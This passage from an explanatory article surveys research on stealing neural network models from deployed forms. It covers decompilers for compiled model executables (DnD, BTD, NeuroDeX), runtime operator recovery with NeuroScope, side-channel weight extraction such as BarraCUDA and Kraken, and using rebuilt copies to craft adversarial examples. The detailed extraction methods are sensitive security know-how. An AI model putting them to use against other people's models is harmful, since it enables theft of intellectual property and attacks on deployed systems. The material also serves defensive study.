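TVM sometimes inserts code that reshapes the input just before a convolution, which causes more trouble because the positions in the formula then no longer follow the shape of the kernel. For one convolution in ResNet18, an image classifier, Liu and colleagues' decompiler calculated 8.44 kernels when the true number was 128. This happened in a program compiled with TVM's optimisations turned off, so unoptimised programs aren't always easier to read than optimised ones.

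### Calls to known libraries

Some compilers, including Microsoft's NNFusion and Google's XLA, produce programs that call existing mathematical libraries for some of the arithmetic. For example, NNFusion's code for a convolution is a short wrapper that calls MlasGemm, a matrix-multiplication routine from an open-source Microsoft library.

The library code is the same in every model, so an analyst who has identified it once can recognise it in the others. Each call to the library reveals the operator type, and its arguments include the address of the weights and the dimensions as plain integers. For this reason, Liu and colleagues consider such programs much easier to decompile than the self-contained ones that TVM and Glow produce. Generating specialised code for each operator removes this pattern.

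Compiled code can still contain calls to standard library functions. Softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, needs an exponential function, and the compiled code may call the standard one. The Glow compiler implements the word lookup in language models with memcpy, the standard routine for copying memory. The number of bytes copied gives the length of the vector that represents each word.

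### Where the weights are

The four weights of the small convolution take up 16 consecutive bytes, separate from the input. Larger operators store their weights the same way, and TVM puts the whole model's parameters into one continuous buffer. Once an analyst knows which argument points to an operator's weights, they can run the program to see where those weights begin and end.

The size of the memory region that holds a convolution's weights also gives the number of kernels, which the formula for one output does not include. In the ResNet in *DnD*, the first convolution uses 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights for each output. Its weights occupy 1,728 bytes, or 432 four-byte numbers, so it must have 432/27 = 16 kernels.

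Layout optimisation changes the order of the weights within the region. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the compiler cuts the weights of a convolution with 256 kernels of size 128×3×3 into blocks of 32×32. Weights that would normally be next to each other are then 1,024 places apart. This spacing is regular, so it reveals the block size.

### Recognising the compiler

An analyst who knows which compiler produced a program also knows what argument order and weight layouts to expect. Compilers can produce very different code from the same network. Liu and colleagues counted about 11,000 instructions in 39 functions for ResNet18 compiled with Glow, and about 61,000 instructions in 204 functions with optimised TVM.

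One paper describes a neural network trained to recognise the compiler, and whether optimisation was on, from the sequence of instruction names. The network made no errors on the image models in a public ONNX collection. According to the paper, people can easily tell the difference too.

The optimisation level also affects what can be recovered from the compiled code. Without optimisation, TVM turns each batch normalisation into a chain of eleven simple operators, including a square root and a division, so its parameters remain separate in the program. With optimisation, TVM folds the batch normalisation into the preceding convolution. The optimised version of ResNet18 has 19,200 fewer parameters, probably because of this folding.

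Instruction patterns are less reliable for recognising individual operators. Liu and colleagues also trained a network for this task, with a separate version for each compiler release, and reported nearly perfect results. Li and colleagues found that about 58% of the network's training data for TVM, and 18% for Glow, also appeared in the test data. When they retrained it without the overlap, it often failed on code from other releases of the same compiler and made mistakes even on code from the same release. They didn't repeat the test for recognising the compiler, which is much easier. Methods based on the formulas should work better on new releases.

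## How is a full model rebuilt from a compiled binary?

Decompilation rebuilds a usable high-level model from a compiled one. An analyst has to work out which operator each function computes, how the operators connect, what their dimensions are and where each weight belongs, and then test whether the rebuilt model behaves like the compiled program. An error in one step can cause errors in later ones. For example, an analyst who mistakes a convolution for a fully connected operator will look for the wrong dimensions and then put the weights in the wrong places.

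Three research systems automate most of this work. DnD (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the program without running it. BTD, short for "Bin to DNN" (Liu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2023), also records what the program does as it runs. NeuroDeX (Li and colleagues, 2025) does this too, and uses a large language model to interpret parts of the code.

All three assume that the analyst has the complete, unobfuscated program and that it runs on an ordinary processor rather than an accelerator. They don't need function names, which developers often strip before shipping. BTD and NeuroDeX also need one input in the right format, but its content doesn't matter.

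### Naming the operators

DnD first looks for the functions that compute operators. Its candidates are all functions that contain nested loops or call a standard mathematical routine such as the exponential. The function that calls the most candidates probably runs the whole network, so DnD drops any candidate that this function doesn't call.

It then uses symbolic execution, which runs code on named unknowns instead of values and yields the formula the code computes. DnD treats the loop counters as the unknowns. For the small convolution with a 3×3 input and a 2×2 kernel, this gives

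output[row][col] += input[row+i][col+j] × weight[i][j]

DnD treats the loop counters as unknowns, so it needs only one pass through the loops, whereas an ordinary run would execute this line 16 times with different numbers. It rewrites the line as a sum of products over i and j, and records each counter's starting value, step size and number of repetitions. It also turns unrolled loops back into ordinary ones and splits off a fused ReLU as a separate operator.

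DnD identifies which operator the formula represents by comparing it with a set of templates. Wu, Kim and colleagues made these by building a tiny ONNX model for each operator, compiling it with Glow and extracting its formula in the same way. The comparison ignores differences that don't affect the result, such as a + b instead of b + a. A convolution has the same formula whatever the compiler and processor, so templates from Glow also work on TVM's code.

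The researchers could make templates for 59 of the 70 operators in their collection of 37 models, and 30 of the models use only those 59. The other 11 include recurrent operators, which take their own earlier output as input, and some operators that Glow can't compile.

At this stage, BTD uses a small neural network to predict a function's operator from the names of its instructions, read in order, without extracting a formula. Processors have many instructions that do almost the same thing, so BTD first splits the names into common fragments. For example, mulps and vmulps both multiply several floating-point numbers at once and share the fragment "mulps". The network predicts yes or no separately for each type of operator, so a fused function can receive two labels, such as convolution and ReLU. Liu and colleagues trained the network on 15 public image classifiers, using the compiler's records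 as the correct answers.

This classifier's training data overlapped with its test data. Liu and colleagues kept the test models out of the training set, but different image classification models often contain identical operators, which probably compile to the same code.

After Li and colleagues retrained the classifier without the overlap, it identified 55% to 80% of functions in TVM programs on average, depending on the version and optimisation level, and 73% to 79% in Glow programs. In the worst case, a fully optimised MobileNetV2 (a small image classifier for phones), it identified less than 3%. This seriously weakens the claim that BTD can recognise operators in models it wasn't trained on. It doesn't affect BTD's later steps, which recovered every model in the comparison once Li and colleagues had corrected the operator names.

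NeuroDeX uses a language model to name the operator that each function implements. Ghidra, a free decompiler, first turns the function into C-like code. The language model then chooses from the operators that remain after the shape checks for TVM programs, and from the full list of operators for Glow programs.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, NeuroDeX correctly named 99.22% of operators in TVM programs and 97.62% in Glow programs. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 did about as well, but the smaller GPT-4o mini recognised only 31% to 37% of the operators in three Glow programs.

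NeuroDeX analyzes fused functions by tracing their extra arguments. If an extra argument is the output of an earlier operator, the function must be adding the outputs of two branches of the network. If the argument comes from the stored weights, NeuroDeX follows it through the code to a multiplication or an addition. The language model then checks the end of the function for an activation such as ReLU.

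### Connecting them

BTD runs the program, logs the addresses each function receives, and matches outputs to inputs. This takes a few seconds. For TVM programs compiled without optimisation, every graph BTD recovered was identical to the original.

DnD finds the connections between operators without running the binary. It uses the range of each loop counter to calculate the lowest and highest address that an operator writes to. The small convolution writes from output[0][0] to output[1][1]. If a later operator reads from addresses that overlap this range, it takes the convolution's output as its input. DnD also uses these address ranges to separate data from weights. If an operator multiplies two values, and no earlier operator writes to the address of one of them, that value is a weight.

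### Recovering the dimensions

BTD gets dimensions from a trace, which is a record of every instruction that a function executes and every address it uses. The full trace of one large convolution can fill hundreds of gigabytes and take hours to record. BTD needs the formula for only one output value, so it records only one pass through the outermost loop. It then uses taint analysis, working backwards from the output to discard every instruction that did not contribute to it. For convolutions compiled with Glow, this cut the average trace from about 12.5 million instructions to about 104,000. Symbolically executing the remaining instructions produces a formula for that output, with memory addresses in place of variable names.

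For the small convolution, the formula contains four products. The addresses of the four inputs, measured in bytes from the lowest, are 0, 4, 12 and 16. Each number takes up 4 bytes. Liu and colleagues reason from these offsets as follows:

- **Kernel size.** The gap after offset 4 shows that the kernel is two places wide. Kernels are normally square, so its size is 2×2.
- **Input channels.** The formula uses four inputs and the kernel covers four places, so there is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1 input channel. With a colour image, the formula would contain 12 inputs and the answer would be 3.
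- **Row length.** The next row starts at offset 12, so each row holds 12 / 4 = 3 numbers, and the input is 3×3.
- **Padding.** If the previous operator's output is also 3×3, there is no padding. If it is only 1×1, the remaining places must be a border of zeros with a width of (3 − 1) / 2 = 1.

BTD gets the number of kernels, which equals the number of output channels, from the size of the memory region that holds the weights:

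O = M_w / (I × K²)

Here O is the number of output channels, M_w the number of weights in the region, I the number of input channels and K the width of the kernel. The small convolution has four weights, so O = 4 / (1 × 2²) = 1.

The last unknown is the stride, the number of places that the kernel moves at a time. It follows from the standard relation between the heights of a convolution's input and output:

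H_out = ⌊(H_in + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1

In this formula, S is the stride, P is the padding, H_in is the height of the input before padding, and the brackets mean rounding down. BTD calculates the heights from the sizes of the memory regions. If the image is square and has no padding, H_in is the square root of M_in / I, where M_in is the number of values in the input region. BTD calculates the output height the same way, using the output region and O. For the small convolution, the heights are √9 = 3 and √4 = 2. The formula becomes 2 = ⌊(3 − 2) / S⌋ + 1, so the stride is 1.

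NeuroDeX uses the same relation but treats stride and padding as two unknowns. It starts at stride 1 and padding 0, tries larger values in order, and keeps the first pair that fits. This gives the right answer for the small convolution, even though stride 2 with padding 1 would also fit. BTD's offsets rule out a stored border of zeros, because with that border each row would hold five numbers and the third offset would be 20 instead of 12. Keeping the first fit seems to do little harm in practice, since the few errors in operator settings that Li and colleagues report involve other types of operator.

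Some settings are easier to find by experiment. For max pooling, NeuroDeX records the operator's real input and output, then tries different kernel sizes, strides and paddings until its own calculation reproduces the output exactly. Average pooling code shows the kernel size more directly, because it multiplies by one over the number of values it averages. A constant of 0.020408 is 1/49, so the kernel is 7×7. The language model reads these constants from the decompiled code and sometimes misinterprets them. It inferred a kernel width of 17 from 0.00591716, which is 1/169, when the correct width is 13.

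BTD has rules for correcting its own errors. One rule corrected the convolution in ResNet18 for which BTD had calculated 8.44 kernels. Dimensions must be whole numbers, so BTD rejected the result and used the shapes of the neighbouring operators, which showed that the convolution receives 64 channels and produces 128. The formula for one output contained 576 multiplications, or 576 / 64 = 9 per input channel, so the kernels had to be 3×3. This gives 128 kernels, the correct number.

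### Reading and reordering the weights

Once the dimensions are known, reading the weights mostly means copying them. BTD saves the relevant memory region while the program runs. DnD puts the range of each counter into its formula to get the address of every weight, then reads the values from the program file.

The copied numbers may still be in the wrong order. For example, the compiler had cut the weights of the convolution with 256 kernels of size 128×3×3 into blocks. The formula for one output uses weights at positions 0, 1024, 2048, 32, 1056, 2080, 64 and so on. The first three form one row of the kernel, so neighbours in a row are 1,024 places apart. The fourth, 32 places after the first, belongs to the next input channel. BTD calculates from these gaps that each block covers 32 output channels and 1,024 / 32 = 32 input channels.

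This is enough to move every weight back to its position in the standard order. For example, the compiler stored the weight for output channel 1, input channel 2, row 0 and column 1 of the kernel, counting from zero, at position 1 × 1,024 + 2 × 32 + 1 = 1,089. Its position in the standard order is 1 × 1,152 + 2 × 9 + 1 = 1,171, because each kernel has 128 × 9 = 1,152 weights and each of its channels has nine.

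NeuroDeX needs less detective work for TVM programs, since the shape checks contain the dimensions of the blocks.

BTD's method depends on the program loading the weights in a predictable order. It worked for 33 of 34 convolutions whose weights TVM had rearranged. The exception, in ResNet18, left about 73,000 weights in the wrong order. These were only 0.6% of the model's weights, but the rebuilt model did not behave like the original. The share of weights recovered is a poor measure of success because one scrambled layer spoils the input to every layer after it.

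Size was less of a problem. VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, was the largest model tested, and the rebuilt version passed the behaviour test. Liu and colleagues report the error for VGG16's TVM version as less than 0.1% in their introduction and as zero in their detailed results.

### Testing the rebuilt model

Folding and fusion during compilation change the model's graph, so even a perfect reconstruction of the compiled program can look different from the developer's original model. An analyst therefore can't check the reconstruction simply by comparing it with the original, even when the original is available.

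Liu and colleagues therefore compared how the original and rebuilt programs behaved. They wrote each recovered image model in PyTorch, compiled it with the same compiler and settings as the original, and ran both programs on 100 images from different categories. They counted the reconstruction as correct only if the labels and confidence scores matched, apart from tiny rounding differences. Each image passes through nearly all of the code, so even 100 images should quickly reveal a serious error in any layer.

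By this standard, BTD rebuilt 59 of 65 executables correctly. All six failures were versions of ResNet18 compiled with TVM. BTD's rules repaired the three versions compiled without optimisation. In the three optimised versions, the researchers had to correct one convolution by looking at the original model, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

Wu, Kim and colleagues tested DnD on 15 programs compiled from three models for three types of processor. Every recovered model had the same operators and connections as the original and gave the same labels for 10,000 test images. The researchers did not compare confidence scores. The models were fairly small, with about 6,000, 80,000 and 3.4 million weights.

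Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 executables, 88 of them without quantisation. They report that the models rebuilt from those 88 all matched the original programs after they had fixed the errors. To fix about half of the operator-naming errors, a person had to read the decompiled code. NeuroDeX named every operator correctly at the first attempt in 29 of the 54 executables it has in common with BTD.

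| | DnD | BTD | NeuroDeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it names operators | Compares formulas with templates | Trained classifier reads instruction names | Language model reads decompiled code |
| Runs the program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Processors in the tests | 32-bit and 64-bit Arm, 64-bit x86 | 64-bit x86 | 64-bit Arm, 64-bit x86 |
| Compilers in the tests | Glow, TVM | Glow, TVM, NNFusion | Glow, TVM |
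| Size of the test | 15 executables, 3 models | 65 executables, 8 models | 96 executables, 12 models |
| Result without quantisation | Same labels for all 15 | 59 correct, 3 more after automatic repair | All 88 matched after corrections, some of them manual |
| Quantised models | No test | No test | 8 executables, approximate copies |

The success rates in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, tests and amount of human help differ. Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running BTD and NeuroDeX on the same programs. Besides the difference in naming operators, they found that BTD took on average 2.8 to 12.8 times as long as NeuroDeX to recover operator types and settings, depending on the compiler and optimisation level. NeuroDeX spent most of its time waiting for the language model and monitoring memory.

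Liu and colleagues left DnD out of this comparison because, they say, it can't analyse optimised programs. That claim is too strong, since DnD correctly separated fused convolutions and ReLUs in its developers' tests. However, they also note that DnD's developers did not examine compiler optimisations in depth, and nobody has shown how well DnD handles TVM's more complicated memory layouts.

A decompiler is useful only as long as compilers keep producing the kind of code it expects. Liu and colleagues reviewed two years of changes to the three compilers in their study. TVM had 4,292 changes, but only 121 concerned code for ordinary processors, and only three of those were large. None of the large changes in any of the compilers affected BTD. Li and colleagues later found that NeuroDeX also worked on TVM 0.17, a much newer release. Glow has stopped changing, as its code repository is now a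 read-only archive.

There is much less evidence for language models. BTD rebuilt FastText, a simple text classifier with three operators, and two small recurrent networks that Glow had broken down into ordinary arithmetic. The DnD study includes GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, only in its count of supported operators. Li and colleagues left out large language models because they knew of no mature way to compile one into a standalone program. The usual inference software stores the weights in a separate file, and an outsider who can read that file does not need a decompiler.

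### Why quantised models come back only approximately

In a quantised program, the stored integers are easy to copy, but the merged scales are harder to find. Integer arithmetic can't multiply by a fraction directly, so TVM's code multiplies by a large integer and then shifts the result to the right, which divides it by a power of two. In an example from Li and colleagues, the code multiplies by 1,868,940,544 and shifts the result 40 places, which is equivalent to multiplying by 1,868,940,544 / 2⁴⁰, or about 0.0017. NeuroDeX reads both numbers from the decompiled code and applies them to the stored weights.

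The information still missing depends on how TVM chose the scales. In its simplest mode, TVM uses the same scale for the whole network, and the result of this calculation is already close to the original weights. In another mode, TVM runs sample data through the network and chooses a separate scale for each operator. Optimisation then combines these scales with other multiplications, and NeuroDeX can't separate them. As a result, each layer's recovered weights are correct relative to one another but too large or too small by an unknown factor.

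In the first layer of the small sensor network, an observer needs only one more number, the scale, to recover all four weights. Subtracting the zero-point of 80 from the four stored integers gives −80, 175, 52 and −24. Without the scale, the observer can't tell whether the first weight is −0.80 or −8.0, but these integers fix the ratios between the weights. The second weight, for example, must be 175 / (−80), or about −2.19, times the first.

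NeuroDeX learns these factors from the program's behaviour. It sends images through the executable, records the labels, and trains a copy to reproduce them. This training changes only the factors and keeps the already recovered weights fixed. ResNet18 has 11.7 million weights but only 69 operators, so very few unknowns remain.

As a check, Li and colleagues trained a network with the correct architecture but random starting weights on the same 5,000 images. For models with 1,000 possible labels, its top prediction matched the executable's label at most 0.6% of the time. The rebuilt models' agreement with the executables therefore came almost entirely from the stored integers.

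The researchers tested four image classifiers in both modes. On average, the copy's first choice matched the executable's label for 72% of the images, and its top five choices included that label for 86%. The paper calls these figures top-1 and top-5 accuracy, but they measure how often the copy agrees with the executable, not how often either classifies an image correctly.

The copies with learned factors did better than those with a single shared scale. Their top predictions matched the executable's at least 73.0% of the time, while the match rate with a shared scale fell as low as 26.4%. This is surprising, because a shared scale leaves less to work out. Li and colleagues explain that it blurs the boundaries between classes, so a small numerical difference can change the answer. The two smaller networks, MobileNetV2 and MnasNet, were affected most, and the researchers also had difficulty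 determining their shared scale.

Part of the remaining gap arises because the executable calculates with integers and rounds as it goes, while NeuroDeX's copy uses floating-point numbers. A copy that repeated the integer arithmetic step by step should give the same answers as the program, but Li and colleagues wanted an ordinary floating-point model, which is easier to reuse and to attack.

### What a rebuilt model makes possible

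A rebuilt model runs in a framework such as PyTorch, which can compute the gradients that make adversarial examples much easier to find. Wu, Kim and colleagues demonstrated this on a microcontroller board from the chip maker NXP. They used NXP's development software to install a small image classifier on the board, then extracted the program and rebuilt the model with DnD. The copy gave the same labels as the board for 1,000 images.

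Before the attack, the classifier on the board classified 88.4% of the images correctly. Adversarial examples made without access to the model reduced this to 57.3%, and those made with the rebuilt copy reduced it to 11.4%, with the same limit on how much each image could be changed. The attack worked on a commercial chip, but the researchers had written the application themselves, so the test does not show that the attack works on a finished product.

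Liu and colleagues instead measured how quickly an attack finds adversarial examples. In 20 minutes, they found 34,780 using a rebuilt ResNet18 and 228 by sending inputs to the compiled program. They allowed changes ten times as large as in the DnD test, so many of the altered pictures may be visibly different. Their target was the fully optimised TVM version of ResNet18, which BTD couldn't rebuild without help from the original model, so the attack presumably used the copy corrected with that help.

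They also used the rebuilt ResNet18 to generate images with DeepInversion, which adjusts an image until the model responds to it as it would to a typical training image. Other researchers had shown that such images can train a new network to competitive accuracy. The rebuilt model produced images with recognisable content, while the same experiment on the compiled program, which provides no gradients, produced only noise.

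Decompilation can also help a model's owner. A company that has lost a model but still has an old program compiled from it could rebuild the model and move it to new hardware. Liu and colleagues extracted models from programs for x86 processors and recompiled them for graphics processors, which only required different compiler settings. When they recompiled models for the original type of processor, they found no noticeable difference in size or speed.

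Both teams also suggest that owners could repair or harden a compiled model after rebuilding it. The recompilation tests support this, since a repaired model would have to be recompiled into a working program. But Liu and colleagues recompiled the models unchanged, so they did not test a repair.

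## What leaks when a model runs through an interpreter or on an accelerator?

Decompilers need code that a compiler generated for one particular network. An interpreter's code is general-purpose, so it shows which operators the interpreter supports but not which ones the network uses. This isn't a problem with LiteRT, because anyone can read the model file, but many chip makers supply interpreters with proprietary file formats. Wu and colleagues explain that a static tool would have to work out what each field in such a file means and trace its effect through several layers of general-purpose code, which earlier tools can't do.

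Accelerators expose less. If the small sensor network ran entirely on one, an observer would see the input readings (1, 1) and the output score 1.087, but none of the values in between.

### Recognising operators by their behaviour

A convolution does the same mathematics in every runtime, even when the code differs. Wu and colleagues used this fact to build NeuroScope (USENIX Security 2025), which records each operator's input and output values and infers the operator from them.

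In the small network, for example, the first layer would return −1.3 and 0.723 for the readings (1, 0) without the fused ReLU, but 0 and 0.723 with it. Over many inputs, outputs with many exact zeros and no negative numbers suggest a ReLU.

To find the operators, NeuroScope first searches the runtime for functions with deeply nested loops and vectorised instructions, then runs the model and notes which of these functions execute. For each one, it logs the memory addresses the loops use. The largest cluster of addresses that a function writes to is its output buffer, and the largest cluster it reads from is its input buffer. Two equally large clusters of reads mean the operator has two inputs, as an addition does. NeuroScope saves the contents of these buffers each time the function runs.

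The saved values are flat lists, so eight numbers could be a 4×2 table or a 2×2×2 block. The operator's settings and weights are unknown too. There are too many combinations to try, so NeuroScope uses one neural network to choose the operator type from 12 options and others to predict one setting each, such as the kernel width or the stride. The networks take the input list followed by the output list, along with simple statistics such as the number of zeros, the mean and the ratio of the two lengths.

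The training data is synthetic. A program picked an operator, generated a random input with random settings and weights, and calculated the output. It made 100,000 input-output pairs for each operator type without using any vendor's compiler or chip, so the trained networks aren't tied to one product. On synthetic pairs kept out of training, NeuroScope identified the operator correctly 98.13% of the time. Without the statistics, accuracy fell to 88.71%.

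To reconstruct the graph, NeuroScope matches buffer addresses, as BTD does, and it writes the result as an ONNX file.

### How the CPU fallback exposes hidden steps

NeuroScope can't look inside an accelerator, so it forces the runtime to run the model on the ordinary processor (the CPU). Because accelerators typically support only some operators, most runtimes include CPU versions of all of them and use these when the accelerator is missing. Wu and colleagues made the accelerator unavailable to the runtime, so every operator ran on the CPU, where they could record it. This fallback keeps the software working, but it also removes the secrecy that the accelerator would have provided.

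NeuroScope worked on both accelerator boards it was tested on. It doesn't work for TensorRT on NVIDIA's Jetson computers, because TensorRT has no CPU fallback. It would presumably also fail if the model file held only instructions for the accelerator. The analyst must be able to debug the device, so a manufacturer can block NeuroScope by disabling the debugging functions.

### What NeuroScope recovered

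Wu and colleagues tested four models on two boards, one from NXP and one from Texas Instruments (TI). LeNet-5 and LSTM-MNIST recognise handwritten digits, ResNet-18 classifies photographs and Char-RNN classifies names. The team knew the true architectures, so they could check every result. NeuroScope normally records ten runs of a model and takes a majority vote. The table gives accuracy for single recordings and for complete architectures after the vote.

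| Board | Model | Operator types correct, one recording | Whole architecture correct, ten recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXP i.MX RT1050 | LeNet-5 | 98.6% | 100% |
| NXP i.MX RT1050 | ResNet-18 | 98.6% | 92% |
| TI SK-TDA4VM | LeNet-5 | 97.4% | 100% |
| TI SK-TDA4VM | ResNet-18 | 99.0% | 99% |
| TI SK-TDA4VM | Char-RNN | 98.85% | 100% |
| TI SK-TDA4VM | LSTM-MNIST | 96.26% | 100% |

All the wrong architectures came from confusing average pooling with max pooling. An analyst could correct most of these errors by hand, because max pooling always outputs one of its input values, while average pooling usually doesn't.

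The fifth model is weaker evidence. It was an image classifier in a closed format that came with the software for a third board, NXP's i.MX 8M Plus. NeuroScope recovered 58 operators, and Wu and colleagues identified the architecture as MobileNet v2, but they had no original model to check this against. They describe pairs of convolutions and ReLUs, followed by average pooling and softmax. MobileNet v2 also has residual connections, which require additions, and they don't mention any. Either their description is incomplete or the match is less exact than the paper claims.

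The team then used a public MobileNet v2 to create adversarial examples for the board. With a moderate limit on the changes, these examples reduced the board's accuracy from 74.4% to 37.6%, while examples made with a different public architecture reduced it to 49.9%. With the strictest limit, the two attacks had nearly equal effects, reducing accuracy to 61.2% and 63.8%.

NeuroScope doesn't recover weights. Wu and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest finding the weight buffers in the same way as the input and output buffers. A program could then try possible memory layouts until the operator's calculated output matched the recorded one.

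The recordings already contain information about the weights. In the small network, the last operator turns (0.45, 0.487) into 1.087, (0, 0.723) into 0.423 and (1.25, 0) into 2.2. These three runs give three equations, whose solution is weights of 2 and 1 and a bias of −0.3. A large layer would need many more runs, and a fused ReLU would hide the negative outputs. NeuroScope doesn't attempt this calculation.

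### Recognising an architecture by its radiation

An analyst who can neither debug a device nor force the model to run on its CPU can still take physical measurements. A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic radiation vary with the operations it performs and the data it processes. *Guess My Weight* (2026) cites earlier studies that recovered activation functions from timing, and layer types and inputs from power or radiation.

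Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, placed a probe over the chip of a Jetson Nano while TensorRT engines ran on its graphics processor. They recorded 15 well-known image classifiers and could easily tell them apart, both by eye and with a trained classifier. The attack needs only a recording of the signal from one run. The three DenseNets produced similar patterns but took different amounts of time. NasNet took about as long as EfficientNetB4, but its signal often dropped almost to zero.

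The attacker has to know in advance that the device runs one of these 15 architectures, because the classifier would assign one of them to a custom network too. The researchers also trained and tested the attack on the same device, and they slowed its graphics processor to 76 MHz, less than a tenth of its maximum speed. The result shows that radiation can identify a standard architecture, but unlike NeuroScope, the method can't reconstruct an unfamiliar one.

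### Measuring weights

Weights affect the signal much less than operators do, but an attacker can find the weights by using the running sum inside a convolution. The chip multiplies an input by a weight, adds the product to the sum, and stores the new sum over the old one. The signal depends partly on how many bits change when the old sum is overwritten. An attacker who knows the inputs can calculate this number for every possible weight and keep the weight whose predictions best match the measurements.

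Suppose the sum starts at zero and the first weight is 3. The table shows how many bits change for each of four inputs, and how many would change under two wrong guesses of the weight.

| Weight | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 | Input 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The measurements rule out 5 but not 6, because 6 is double 3 and doubling a number only shifts its bits. The next addition can distinguish 3 from 6. If the first input is 1 and the next product is also 1, the sum goes from 3 to 4, which changes three bits, or from 6 to 7, which changes one. Other calculations add a lot of noise to real signals, so the attacker needs a great many traces.

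In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract weights from versions of EfficientNet, an image classifier, running as TensorRT engines. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and has an identical device to practise on. Recording the traces took ten days on a Jetson Nano with 16-bit floating-point weights, and one day on the newer Jetson Orin Nano with 8-bit integers. Later papers give different trace counts. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports about 15 million, while Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues use 12.24 million to simulate the attack in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026).

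After recording and aligning the traces, the attacker needs five or six minutes of computing for each weight. The smallest standard EfficientNet has 5.3 million weights, so one machine would need about 60 years at six minutes each. Many machines could share the work, and the BarraCUDA team considers models of moderate size within reach of well-funded attackers. But the team extracted only some of the weights. Four of its five members later worked on a faster attack and still called extracting all layers a challenge, mainly because of the computing each weight requires.

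In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked Tensor Cores, the parts of NVIDIA's graphics processors that specialise in multiplying matrices. These perform many calculations at once, which normally adds noise. But in the two-layer network they attacked, 16 of the simultaneous results used the same weight with different inputs, so the researchers predicted the combined effect of all 16. They extracted all 288 8-bit weights in the first layer. The paper gives two averages for the number of traces needed, 300,000 and 100,000, both far below the millions BarraCUDA needed. For one weight, combining signals from three moments in each run reduced the number to about 10,000.

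### Why deeper layers are harder

Kraken makes the first layer much easier to extract, but Qaiss and colleagues found that a network's depth is a separate obstacle to extraction. In their noise-free simulations, an attack on AES, a standard encryption method, recovered the whole key with fewer than ten traces, while even 150,000 traces did not recover every weight of an eight-layer image classifier exactly.

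Rounding is part of the problem. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. If the running sum is 8, adding a product of 0.500 or 0.503 gives the same stored result, 8.5, so the attacker can't distinguish the weights that produced them. Sums tend to grow as the chip adds more products, which makes such collisions more common.

The values in deeper layers also vary less, because the network reduces a picture to a few features. This makes wrong guesses harder to rule out. An attacker who works through the layers in order must also calculate each layer's inputs from the weights already recovered, which may contain errors.

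An attacker may not need the exact weights, though. In the simulation, 5,000 noise-free traces were enough to make a copy of the eight-layer network that was about as accurate as the original. The 11-layer VGG-11 needed 20,000, and 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the researchers' count. The ResNet-18 attempt cost more than $5,000 in computing. BarraCUDA used far more traces, so a larger noise-free attack on ResNet-18 might still work, but it would be expensive.

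Realistic noise made the results much worse. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in BarraCUDA's measurements by reproducing its setting, in which the weights were random and each step of the attack used the true values of all earlier weights. Their simulated attack recovered about 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's, similar to BarraCUDA's results. When they used a trained model and natural images, and didn't give the attack any true weights, it recovered 33.9% of the first layer and 1.74% of the second from the same number of traces.

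This is strong evidence that this method can't practically recover a whole floating-point model. It's weaker evidence about integer models, which the researchers didn't test, and about attacks with better measurements, such as Kraken's. Even a partial copy can be useful, since attackers in the noise-free experiments who had recovered the early layers needed less data to train the rest.

### Precision, fusion and the choice of hardware

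Quantisation to 8 bits leaves only 256 possible values for each weight, compared with about 35,000 for a 16-bit floating-point weight between −5 and 5. Integer sums that fit in the register also don't lose small differences to rounding. Kraken adds that tools often choose the scale so that the largest weight gets an extreme integer, so an observer knows that this integer must occur somewhere.

But the Tensor Core instruction attacked in Kraken adds the products of four weights before it stores a result. Guessing all four weights together would mean trying about 4.3 billion combinations. Kraken avoids this by setting three of the four inputs to zero. BarraCUDA also needed chosen inputs for 8-bit weights, but not for 16-bit ones. An attacker can choose the pixels that enter the first layer, but later layers receive whatever the network calculates. The advantage of having fewer candidate values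 for each 8-bit weight may therefore disappear after the first layer.

Fusing a ReLU into a convolution makes little difference to NeuroScope or to a physical attack. NeuroScope treats the fused pair as a separate operator type and recognised 99.66% of the synthetic examples. Other fused combinations would need new training data, which Wu and colleagues estimate would take one or two days' work for each new operator. In a physical attack, the running sums remain measurable because they form inside the convolution, before the ReLU. Running a whole subgraph on an accelerator hides much more from NeuroScope than fusion does, if the runtime has no CPU fallback.

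The hardware also determines how close an observer can get. The Jetson Orin Nano's silicon is exposed, so a probe can sit directly above it. On a desktop graphics card, the attacker would have to remove the cooler and risk overheating the chip. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues therefore tried an antenna one metre from an NVIDIA RTX 4090, behind glass, while the card ran a small Llama language model. They assumed they already knew seven weights in each of three groups and looked for the eighth. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one group, fifth in another and twelfth in the last. They don't consider this attack practical yet. Metal shielding would stop it, but wouldn't stop a probe inside an opened device. Defending against such a probe would require changing the calculation itself, for example by mixing in random values or varying the order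 of the steps.

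## Who else sees the model while it is being converted?

A company that converts a model on the developer's behalf receives the original, so it does not have to work backwards from what conversion left behind, as an attacker who starts from the shipped model does. The original's weights are usually at full precision, its batch normalisation is still separate, and nobody has encrypted or disguised anything.

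Developers have practical reasons to accept this. Gao, Haghifam and colleagues (2024), in *PROTEUS*, point out that people who design networks often lack the skills to make them run fast, and that chip makers don't disclose every feature of their hardware. Some optimisation companies also keep their compilers secret, so developers have to send them the model.

### What hosted services receive

Qualcomm's AI Hub compiles models for devices with the company's chips. According to Qualcomm's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the developer uploads a trained model, for example in PyTorch or ONNX format. The service compiles it, runs it on a real device, reports how long each layer takes and returns the compiled version. It can also quantise an ONNX model, in which case it receives more precise weights than the users' copies will contain.

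The developer also uploads input data to check the compiled model's accuracy. If those inputs come from the training set, the service holds training records, so nobody would have to infer them from the weights.

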